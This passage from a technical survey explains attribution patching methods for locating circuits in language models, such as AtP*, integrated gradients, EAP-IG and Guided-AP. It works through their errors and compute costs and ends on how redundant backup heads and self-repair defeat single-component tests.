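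They recommend running edge attribution patching first, then ACDC on the remaining edges. This combination did better on the documentation task than edge attribution patching alone. ACDC can then remove false positives, but it never tests edges that the first step discarded.

The choice of score matters more here than in exact patching. Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence from the full model's output. This divergence is never negative and is zero on the unpatched clean run, so the clean run is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. AtP would therefore estimate the effect of every edge as zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task scores such as the logit difference.

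### Saturation: when the slope is flat

Kramár and colleagues found two common ways that AtP gives an important component a tiny score. The more frequent one in their attention experiments involves attention weights, which set how much a head copies from each earlier token. The head multiplies a query vector from the current token by a key vector from each earlier token, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid curve σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

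Suppose a head puts a weight of σ(8) = 0.9997 on "Mary" in the clean run, and patching the key for "Mary" lowers the sigmoid's input from 8 to −2. The new weight is σ(−2) = 0.119, so the true change is −0.88. The slope of the sigmoid at 8 is σ(8) × (1 − σ(8)), or about 0.000335. Multiplying this slope by the change in input, −10, gives an estimated change of −0.003.

The estimate is about 260 times too small. If each full unit of attention to "Mary" adds 3 to the logit difference, the true effect of the patch is −2.6, but AtP estimates −0.01. A researcher who verifies only the highest-ranked components would probably not test this key. AtP can miss heads with the clearest roles in this way, because a head that attends almost entirely to one token has an attention weight close to 1.

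Starting from the corrupted run gives a very different estimate. The slope at −2 is 0.105 and the distance is +10, so AtP estimates a change of +1.05, about 19% more than the true change of +0.88. An error of that size would do no harm in a search. But running AtP in both directions can still miss a large effect. If the input moves from 8 to −8, the curve is nearly flat at both ends, so the estimated change in each direction is about 0.005, while the weight moves by 0.999.

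Kramár and colleagues correct this by computing the softmax exactly and using the linear estimate only for what comes after it:

corrected estimate = (attention weights with the patched query or key − clean attention weights) · (gradient of the score with respect to the attention weights)

In the example, this correction, called the query-key fix, multiplies the true change of −0.88 by the gradient of 3, which gives −2.6. For queries, it combines the saved corrupted queries with the saved clean keys, which takes about as much compute as ordinary attention. Keys are harder because each key affects the attention of every later token, so the compute for a direct calculation would grow with the cube of the prompt length. But patching one key leaves the other tokens' attention weights in the same proportions to each other, and a shortcut based on this makes the growth quadratic, as in ordinary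 attention. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

Neurons also have a curved activation function, so Kramár and colleagues define a neuron's activation as its value after that function. The patch is then applied after the function, so the curve cannot distort the estimate. This doesn't work for an edge into a neuron, because a change along the edge has to pass through the function. For edges, they propose recomputing the neuron's output before applying the gradient, which is similar to the correction for attention.

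### Cancellation: when two effects nearly balance

AtP can also miss a component even when every slope is roughly right. A component affects the score directly, by adding to the stream that the model converts into logits, and indirectly, by changing what later components do. The gradient adds up these effects. When large effects with opposite signs nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can bring the estimated total to about zero.

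Suppose patching a neuron directly lowers the logit difference by 2.0, and a later layer's response raises it by 1.8. The true total effect is −0.2. If AtP estimates the direct effect exactly but puts the indirect effect at 1.99, about 11% too high, its estimate of the total effect is −0.01, a twentieth of the true value.

GradDrop, the second correction, breaks up such balances by running one backward pass for each of the *L* layers, with gradients blocked from flowing through that layer. Each pass gives a new estimate for every component. A component's final score is the sum of the absolute values of its estimates, divided by *L* − 1 because the pass that blocks its own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

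Suppose the same neuron is in a model with 12 layers and its indirect effect runs through only one later layer. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect, so the estimate is −2.0. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives −0.01 as before. The GradDrop score is (2.0 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.19, which is close to the true 0.2 only by luck. The search benefits because the neuron now scores 19 times higher, which makes it much more likely to be verified.

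Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on the three most serious neuron errors that GradDrop corrected in Pythia-12B. In two, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there was presumably between two indirect routes.

The combination of AtP, the query-key fix and GradDrop is called AtP\*. GradDrop uses by far the most compute of the three, and its share grows with the depth of the model. It takes *L* extra backward passes, or the equivalent of (*L* + 1)/2 if the program reuses intermediate results. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, one prompt pair takes about this much:

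| Method | 12 layers (GPT-2 small) | 80 layers (Llama-3.1-70B) |
|---|---|---|
| AtP | 4 forward passes | 4 forward passes |
| AtP with the query-key fix | under 6 | under 6 |
| AtP\* with reuse | under 19 | under 87 |
| AtP\* without reuse | under 30 | under 166 |

Even the largest of these numbers is tiny compared with the number for an exact sweep over neurons. Kramár and colleagues don't use GradDrop for edges, because it multiplies the number of dot products and because opposing routes already show up as separate edges.

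### How well the estimates did on Pythia

The AtP\* paper was the first systematic study of how well AtP finds the components that exact patching would find. Kramár and colleagues used four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They tested single neurons at each token position in one set of experiments, and the query, key, value and output of each attention head at each position in the other. The score was the negative log probability of the right next token.

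They used three single prompt pairs:

- "City: Barcelona, Country:" against the same prompt with Beijing
- A John and Mary sentence with other names
- Two unrelated passages of ordinary text

They also used two larger sets, one with 120 pairs of John and Mary sentences and one with 100 pairs in which the model must choose between "a" and "an".

They measured the cost of verified recall, which is the compute for the estimates plus one forward pass for each component a researcher must test, going down the ranking, to find the true top *K*. A perfect ranking would need only *K* tests. If nine of the true top ten are among the first 15 components and the tenth is in place 40,000, finding nine takes 15 tests, but finding all ten takes 40,000.

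By this measure AtP clearly beat the alternatives, which included testing components in an arbitrary order, patching them in blocks and patching random subsets. AtP\* improved on AtP. On the city prompt in Pythia-12B, AtP ranked many important queries and keys very low, often in heads where patching changed the attention weights a lot. The query-key fix accounted for most of the improvement there. The estimates were only somewhat less effective on the two unrelated passages, so AtP seems to work without a pair of prompts that differ in a single word.

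GradDrop helped less on larger prompt sets. Cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt, so a neuron whose effects cancel on one prompt pair often gets a reasonable estimate on another. For a set of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain AtP for neurons and the query-key fix for attention. They recommend the full AtP\* only for single pairs.

They take the absolute value of each pair's estimate before averaging, but their exact measure averages the effects before taking the absolute value. Estimates with opposite signs therefore cannot cancel across prompts and hide a component, but a component with opposite effects on different pairs may rank high and then fail verification.

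When Kramár and colleagues looked for only 90% of the top components instead of all of them, the results showed that the false negatives left by AtP\* were a small minority of nodes. Errors in the size of the estimates also seem to be concentrated in a few components. In a GPT-2 example from Zhang and colleagues, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. But the few components that AtP\* misses can be anywhere in the ranking.

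### Putting a limit on what was missed

Verifying every remaining component would cancel the saving, so Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical check. It patches random subsets of the components that did not make the top of the AtP\* ranking:

1. Set aside the highest-ranked components, for example the top 1,024.
2. Draw a random subset of the others, including each with a small probability such as 1% or 3%, and pick a random prompt pair.
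3. Patch the whole subset in one forward pass and record the effect.
4. Repeat many times. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it.
5. Find the smallest threshold θ for which a statistical test rejects, for every component, the hypothesis that its effect is θ or more.

The result is a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect above θ". More runs usually lower θ, unless the ranking has missed a component with a large effect. In one example it had, and θ settled fairly early near the true effect of the largest missed component. In another, the ranking had missed no large effects, and θ kept falling with more runs.

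The check saves more compute when the set of prompts is large, because each run draws a new pair and no component has to be tested on every pair. Verifying 1,024 components on all 120 pairs of John and Mary sentences takes about 123,000 forward passes. Kramár and colleagues report that their diagnostic needed substantially less compute than verifying every component this way.

Because subsampling assumes that effects are additive, interactions between components can bias the bound. Suppose a neuron has an effect of 0.5 alone, but its interactions with all the other neurons add up to −15. If each neuron has a 3% chance of inclusion, the expected difference is 0.5 − 0.03 × 15 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect, and the bound could be well below 0.5. With a 1% chance, the expected difference would be 0.35. A total of −15 spread over half a million neurons is an average interaction of only −0.00003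 with each.

Even a correct bound covers only the effect of patching each component alone, so the paths of a redundant mechanism may all appear unimportant.

The same restriction applies to the whole study, because its ground truth is single-component patching. If self-repair hides a component from exact patching, the study doesn't penalize AtP\* for missing it too. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to uncounted false negatives. GradDrop may catch some of these components, since one of its passes blocks the layer that compensates for them. Kramár and colleagues also didn't check whether AtP\* finds the components that human researchers had identified, or how closely its estimates match the true effect sizes.

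They are less sure about coarse components. Patching a whole layer or a window of layers changes more at once, so the response is likely to be less linear, and they suggest ordinary activation patching there. AtP\* also looked notably worse on the John and Mary sentences when they judged it against denoising effects instead of noising effects, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

Kramár and colleagues tested models from one family, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They think their results probably carry over to other language models, but they could not rule out qualitatively different behaviour in the largest ones. Zhang and Wang have since argued that most of AtP's error comes from how the whole network after the patched component responds, while the fixes in AtP\* use only local curvature.

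## Correcting the linear estimate, and what each correction costs

When Zhang and Wang tested their own version of AtP\* on Pythia-410M, it removed only 34% of the error for attention heads. Researchers have proposed several other ways to correct the linear estimate. Some are meant to estimate each component's exact effect more accurately, and others to find a more faithful circuit. A method can do well at one and badly at the other. Some corrections also need more compute than the exact patch they are meant to replace.

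### The part of the error that curvature explains

AtP follows the tangent at the clean activation, so it goes wrong when the slope changes along the way. The next term of the Taylor expansion measures this change. Write δ for the difference between the corrupted and clean activations, and *H* for the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation's entries. Then

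exact effect − AtP estimate = ½ · δᵀ*H*δ + remainder

The quantity δᵀ*H*δ is a single number, the curvature of the score in the direction of the patch. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch's size, so for small patches the curvature term makes up nearly all of the error.

Suppose an activation is a single number that changes by 2, with a slope of −0.5 and a second derivative of −0.6. AtP estimates an effect of −1.0. The curvature term is ½ × (−0.6) × 2² = −1.2, so the corrected estimate is −2.2.

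Zhang and Wang also use this term as a warning sign. Their reliability score is

reliability score = |½ · δᵀ*H*δ| / |AtP estimate|

In the example, the score is 1.2. A score well below 1 means the estimate is probably sound, while a score around 1 means curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign. In a test on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

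The Hessian has to cover every layer after the patch. When researchers patch a neuron just before its activation function, they can easily compute the curvature of that function alone. But in three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network differed from this local value by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting AtP with the local value gave errors above 750%, far larger than those of uncorrected AtP.

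### Adding the curvature back

The formula needs only the Hessian-vector product *H*δ, which can be computed without the full Hessian. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second differentiates the dot product of that gradient with δ to give *H*δ. The Hessian-vector correction adds half of δᵀ*H*δ to the AtP estimate. On Pythia-410M it took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for AtP.

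For a large patch, the remainder can outweigh the curvature term, and the correction overshoots. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into *K* equal steps and measure slope and curvature at the start of each step. Their bound on the remaining error falls with the square of *K*, so five steps cut the bound by a factor of 25.

They measured the error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

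| Model and task | AtP | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

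On Pythia-410M, the error more than doubled with one step. Swapping the name changes the activations so much that the slope and curvature at the clean value poorly predict what happens at the corrupted value. Five steps brought the error back down, but only to about four percentage points below that of plain AtP. The correction also did little for factual prompts, where the corruption replaces one token with a random one.

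The improvement can still determine whether a head is included in a circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 helps detect that a name has occurred twice. It has the seventh-largest exact effect on the John and Mary task, at 0.77, but AtP estimates 0.17 and ranks it 27th. A researcher who kept the top 26 heads, the number in Wang and colleagues' circuit, would have missed it. One correction step raises the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, so the threshold would have flagged it.

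For neurons, the correction helps much only if the patch comes before the activation function, where it reduced the typical error on Pythia-410M from 35% to 12%. Kramár and colleagues patch after the function, where the correction lowered AtP's typical error from 4.3% to 4.0%.

A single step also does little to correct for saturation. In the earlier attention example, where the sigmoid's input moves from 8 to −2, AtP estimated a change of −0.003 instead of −0.88. At 8 the curvature is as small as the slope, so one step only brings the estimate to −0.02. The reliability score of 5 correctly marks the estimate as bad, but the corrected value is still about 44 times too small. Five steps give −0.95, because the later ones start on the steep part of the curve.

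### Averaging slopes along a path

Integrated gradients takes the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted values and uses the average:

estimate(*n*) = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · (average gradient at *m* points between them)

In the sigmoid example, the slopes at 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1 average 0.089. Multiplying by −10 gives an estimate of −0.89, within about 1% of the true change. If only one component's activation changes along the path, the estimate approaches the exact patching effect as the number of points grows. It is therefore unclear why an error of about 40% remained on Gemma's factual prompts with ten points.

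Moving one component at a time takes a lot of compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten points per head require 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang's figure of about 25 GPU-days per task comes from this count.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid this by moving everything at once. Their method, EAP-IG, combines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It blends the numerical representations of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

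estimate(*j* → *i*) = (corrupted output of *j* − clean output of *j*) · (average gradient with respect to *i*'s input over the blended prompts)

The method uses the same five blended prompts for every edge in the model, so it takes about five times as long as edge attribution patching. It also works with KL divergence as the score, because the gradient is zero on the clean prompt but not on a blended one.

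EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those of edge attribution patching on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried in GPT-2 small. The gap was among the largest on subject–verb agreement, in which the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. Edge attribution patching's circuits for this task were completely unfaithful until they could include 1,000 edges, because the method scored the edge from the word representations to the first MLP layer too low, and the task requires that edge.

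EAP-IG found better circuits without consistently better estimates of edge effects. Its errors were only slightly smaller than the simpler method's, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with exact patching. But it was better at picking roughly the top 50 edges, which largely determine whether a circuit works. Averaging just the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well on five of the six tasks, so most of the gain may come from using both gradients.

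On a task about categories, such as diamonds being gems, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, while circuits built from exact patching scores did worse. Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG may have left out heads that work against the right answer. If so, its circuit scored higher on faithfulness because it lacked part of the mechanism.

A straight path can include points where the curve is flat, which add little to the estimate. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *EAP-GP* that with five points on an edge in the John and Mary task, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. EAP-GP instead builds its path step by step, each time making the small change that would bring the model's output closest to its output with the corrupted activation. Building the path takes as many gradient steps as scoring the edges, so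 EAP-GP needs roughly twice the compute of EAP-IG. Faithfulness improved by up to 17.7% in tests on GPT-2 models of three sizes.

EAP-GP no longer follows a straight path, but it still multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between the two activations. Its result is therefore not guaranteed to converge to the patching effect, no matter how many points it uses. The score is better suited to building faithful circuits than to measuring that effect.

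### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Other methods keep AtP's two forward passes and one backward pass but change how the backward pass treats the curved parts of the network.

Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. For an activation function, RelP uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. In GELU, GPT-2's activation function, the slope at an input of −1 is −0.08 and the ratio is 0.16. RelP also treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, as Nanda had suggested for AtP.

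*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates with exact patching on 100 John and Mary pairs in eight models. For MLP layers in GPT-2 large, the correlation rose from 0.006 with AtP to 0.956 with RelP. The gain was much smaller in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.62. For attention layers in GPT-2 small, RelP was slightly worse than AtP, at 0.96 against 0.98. These tests patched the outputs of whole layers, which are also the components that take the least compute to patch exactly.

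RelP is mainly meant for accurately estimating the effects of individual components, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used it to build circuits from dictionary features in Pythia-70M. These circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten points, and required far fewer passes. The user has to choose suitable rules for each type of model, and these experiments did not use a rule for attention.

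GIM, or gradient interaction modifications, estimates what happens when several components change together. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a kind of self-repair inside a single attention head. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two tokens that supply the same information. If a researcher removes one token's attention score, the softmax moves that weight to the other token, and the output stays the same.

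The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let *s* stand for a token's attention weight and *g* for how much the score changes per unit of attention to that token. The gradient for the attention score of token *j* is

gradient(*j*) = *s*ⱼ × sum over the other tokens *k* of *s*ₖ(*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ)

If the tokens that receive attention supply the same information, their values of *g* are equal and every difference is zero. During the backward pass, GIM recomputes the softmax with a higher temperature, which spreads attention more evenly. Tokens with different information then get some weight, so the gradient no longer disappears. Edin and colleagues chose this adjustment because, in experiments, it best matched the effect of removing several scores together.

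GIM also holds the layer-normalisation factor constant and corrects a form of double counting. If an activation of 3 is multiplied by 4 to give one input and by 5 to give another, the inputs are 12 and 15, and their product is 180. Setting the activation to zero changes the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the activation's influence through each input in full. GIM halves this estimate to 180.

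Edin and colleagues report that GIM has the best faithfulness scores on the circuit track of a shared benchmark called MIB. But Zhang and Wang found that on 12 of 13 tasks, GIM estimated the isolated effects of the top five components significantly worse than plain AtP did. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, its error was 55%, three times that of AtP. This is no reason to reject GIM for finding circuits. If either of two tokens is enough on its own, the isolated effect of each is near zero, so a method that gives both a high score fails the accuracy test even though it is right about the mechanism.

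### When a correction costs more than a measurement

The 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients make the Hessian-vector correction look like a bargain, but exact patching is a better comparison. Patching each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, about a thirtieth of the compute for ten-point integrated gradients on each head. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, one prompt pair needs roughly this much:

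| Method | Mainly aims at | Forward passes or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| AtP | Isolated effects | 4 |
| RelP | Isolated effects | 4 |
| GIM | Joint effects, faithful circuits | 4 |
| Hessian-vector correction, all heads together | Isolated effects | about 11, going by running time |
| EAP-IG, five blends | Faithful circuits | about 17 |
| EAP-GP, five points | Faithful circuits | about 32 |
| Exact patching, head by head | Isolated effects | about 1,000 |
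| Hessian-vector correction, head by head | Isolated effects | about 5,000 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points, head by head | Isolated effects | about 31,000 |

The Hessian-vector correction saves compute only if many components share the same backward passes. But if δ contains the changes for all components at once, the product *H*δ mixes each component's own curvature with its interactions with all the others. In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and Zheng found that with all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B included, the combined size of the interactions was typically 77 times a head's own curvature. Repeating the calculation with random signs averages the interactions out, but each repetition needs more passes.

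Correcting components separately avoids the mixing but is no longer faster than exact patching. On Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches. On Gemma-2-9B, a four-step correction of 256 neurons in a layer took 132 seconds, while exactly patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task.

### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

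If an exact patch takes less compute than a careful correction, it makes sense to spend the budget on exact patches. Guided-AP, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, also uses those patches to improve the estimates it never checks. With a budget of 256 measurements for one layer on one prompt, it works like this:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with AtP and rank the neurons by the size of the estimate.
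2. Patch 64 neurons exactly, drawn evenly from eight bands of the ranking.
3. Compute AtP's error for each of the 64 and take the median.
4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates exactly.
5. Add the median error to the estimate of every neuron not yet patched.

This helps because many errors on a given prompt have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with verifying the largest estimates for the same running time. On Gemma-2-9B, the average error fell by 17% on the John and Mary task, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on facts. It fell by 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, where the John and Mary result is based on only ten prompts.

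The error was already small before these reductions. In a comparison on 30 Gemma prompts per task, plain AtP's total error was between 1.4% and 1.8% of the total size of the exact effects, and Guided-AP reduced it to between 0.7% and 1.2%. The average also includes thousands of neurons that have little effect. Because every unmeasured neuron gets the same shift, a neuron with a large effect and an estimate near zero still looks like all the others near zero, so the lower average does little to help a researcher find false negatives.

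Guided-AP can also learn a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads over 50 prompts, then used them to correct the estimate of each head's average effect on 100 new prompts. On factual prompts, the error of these averages fell by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but on the John and Mary task in Qwen2.5-7B, it rose by 52%. The method had measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not have been typical.

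They also tried using past errors to choose which heads to check. With 16 checks per prompt, this did worse on factual prompts in both models than checking the heads with the largest estimates, using the same total compute. In one test on Qwen3-8B, a variant that learned from curvature instead of exact patches lowered the average error by 11%, but recall of the ten largest effects fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

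### What a perfect estimate would still miss

Even a perfect correction would only match exact patching of single components, which ranks both heads of a redundant pair near the bottom. Optimising for faithfulness does not solve this either, because adding the second head does not make the circuit more faithful. Hanna and colleagues wanted to show that EAP-IG's circuits were complete, but did not test this because the available test takes a lot of compute and it is unclear which components to remove. Zhang and Wang likewise acknowledge that better estimates for single components do not make a circuit complete. GIM comes closest to dealing with redundancy, but its softmax adjustment targets tokens that compete for attention within one head. It was not designed for a backup head in a later layer that starts copying the name only after the usual head has stopped.

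## Redundant and distributed mechanisms: what single-component tests cannot see

Two heads are enough to show why single-component tests miss redundancy, even when every measurement is exact.

### When one path is enough

Suppose two heads can each recognise that "John" is the repeated name, and the model answers "Mary" if at least one of them does. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be 1 when the heads send their signal and 0 when they don't, and let *y* be 1 for the right answer. This is an OR relation:

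*y* = *a*₁ + *a*₂ − *a*₁*a*₂

On the clean prompt both heads are at 1, so *y* = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. On the corrupted prompt both are at 0, so *y* = 0. If a researcher sets only *a*₁ to 0 in the clean run, *y* = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the effect is zero, and the same is true of *a*₂. Setting both to 0 lowers *y* from 1 to 0. The two heads together produce the whole behaviour, but a sweep that noises one head at a time gives each a score of zero.

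AtP gives the same scores. The slope with respect to *a*₁ is 1 − *a*₂, which is zero in the clean run. The estimate has no error here, since the exact effect is also zero.

Denoising finds both heads. In the corrupted run, restoring *a*₁ raises *y* from 0 to 1. The slope there is 1 − 0 = 1, so AtP also estimates the effect correctly if it uses the gradient on the corrupted prompt.

In an AND relation, *y* = *a*₁*a*₂, the pattern reverses. Removing either head from the clean run lowers *y* to 0, so noising finds both. Restoring one head in the corrupted run gives 1 × 0 = 0, so denoising finds neither. The slope of *y* with respect to *a*₁ is *a*₂, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so AtP again agrees with exact patching.

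When either of two heads is enough to produce a behavior (an OR relation), a greedy search such as ACDC finds only one of them, because it deletes whichever head it tests first and then has to keep the other. The circuit is perfectly faithful whichever head remains, and nothing in the result shows that the choice was arbitrary.

Comparing the sum of the single effects with the joint effect can show that the effects aren't independent. In the OR example, the single effects sum to 0, while removing both heads has an effect of −1. In the AND example, they sum to −2, and the joint effect is again −1. But if a behaviour depended on one pair of each kind, the sum and the joint effect would both be −2, so a matching total doesn't prove that the effects are independent.

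### What each family of methods recovers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the edges that enter a component into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, in which each input adds its own share. They worked out which edges each family of methods should find:

| Method | Direction | AND edges | OR edges | ADDER edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
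| Greedy search (ACDC) | Noising | All | Some | All |
| Linear estimation (edge attribution patching) | Noising | All | None | All |
| Trained masks (Edge Pruning) | Noising | All | Some | All |
| Greedy search (ACDC) | Denoising | Some | All | All |
| Linear estimation (edge attribution patching) | Denoising | None | All | All |
| Trained masks (Edge Pruning) | Denoising | Some | All | All |

The three methods behaved as predicted on a one-layer transformer that Chen and colleagues built with known gates. "None" applies only to ideal gates. In a trained model, the second path may add a little to the first, so the second path's edges get small scores instead of zero.

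Trained masks keep one edge from an OR gate because the circuit would fail if all of them were removed. In general, the smallest faithful circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate, so searching for a circuit that is both small and faithful favors leaving out the redundant edges.

Chen and colleagues propose running every method in both directions and adding the scores. For edge attribution patching, this means one more backward pass, on the corrupted prompt. In the OR example, each head's slope is 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt. These values are reversed in the AND example, so both heads get a high total in both cases. EAP-IG should also give both heads a nonzero score, because in each example the slope averages ½ along the path from clean to corrupted.

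Comparing the two directions also suggests the type of gate. Edges found only by noising are labeled AND, edges found only by denoising are labeled OR, and edges found by both are labeled ADDER. To check these labels in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges entering the same component. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR edge did little damage. Removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one. But the labels depend on how many edges each circuit keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, it contains weak ADDER edges that the other lacks, and these are mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits the same size, which they assume aligns them best.

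They then compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on three tasks: the John and Mary sentences, completing a range of years, and choosing between words such as "themselves" and "herself". Removing a two-direction circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The gap was largest for edge attribution patching, as expected from the table. Searching in both directions also made repeated runs more consistent. For John and Mary circuits of 1,000 edges, two runs differed on about 90 fewer edges with Edge Pruning, 22 fewer with ACDC and 5 fewer with edge attribution patching.

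Faithfulness improved noticeably for edge attribution patching but stayed about the same for the other two methods. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones. The result still fits their theory, since a second OR path adds no faithfulness, so the removal test is the relevant one for redundancy.

### Backups that stay dormant

Both heads in the OR example are active on the clean prompt. Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it. In preemption, the first stone breaks the window, and the second, which would otherwise have broken it, flies through the empty frame. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Aaron Mueller, who names preemption as one reason researchers fail to recover a complete mechanism. Another reason is that one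 component can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first affecting the output.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal model of preemption. Let *u* be 1 if the prompt contains the needed information and 0 if it doesn't. The main component *x* copies *u*. The backup *f* outputs 0 when *x* equals *u*, and outputs *u* otherwise. The answer is *y* = *x* + *f*.

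On the clean prompt, *x* = 1, *f* = 0 and *y* = 1. Setting *x* to 0 raises *f* to 1, so *y* stays at 1 and noising misses the main component. Denoising finds it, because setting *x* to 1 in the corrupted run raises *y* from 0 to 1. The backup, *f*, is 0 in both runs, so patching it in either direction replaces 0 with 0. AtP and EAP-IG also give it a score of zero, because they multiply their slopes by the difference between the runs. Running a method in both directions therefore finds the main component but not the backup.

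*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that no refinement of such scores can solve this in general. In the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so any score computed from these values would be the same for both.

### How much trained models repair

Wang and colleagues found such backups while checking their John and Mary circuit for missed copies. When they switched off all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started writing the name to the output. They called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". Four of the eight already resembled name movers in the intact model. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two mainly copied the wrong name.

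The 26-head circuit includes these backups but is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing what was left. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. Removing random subsets and whole groups of heads suggested that the circuit was complete. A greedy search for the worst case then found subsets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference. Faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit matches the intact model, would also have favoured a simpler circuit without the backups and negative heads, whose gap was 0.1 logits compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, even though the simpler circuit left out more of the mechanism.

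Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared each layer's direct effect on the answer's logit with the total change in that logit when they ablated the whole layer. Ablation should reduce the logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since it can also disrupt later layers, but for most layers the reduction was smaller.

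When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that normally push the answer's logit down also pushed it down less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary text instead of selected prompts. They define self-repair as the difference between the direct effect removed by ablating a head and the actual drop in the logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families. It was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the direct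 effect that was removed.

Some of the repair happens without backups. Ablating a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so layer normalisation amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. A few neurons that normally counteract the head account for much of the rest. For one head they tested in Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron alone repaired at least 10% of the direct effect in over 40% of the cases they selected.

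Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu measured this opposition in newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave the models true and false statements to judge. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing this core signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (intact) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They then measured the contribution of other parts at each strength:

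contribution = baseline + γλ

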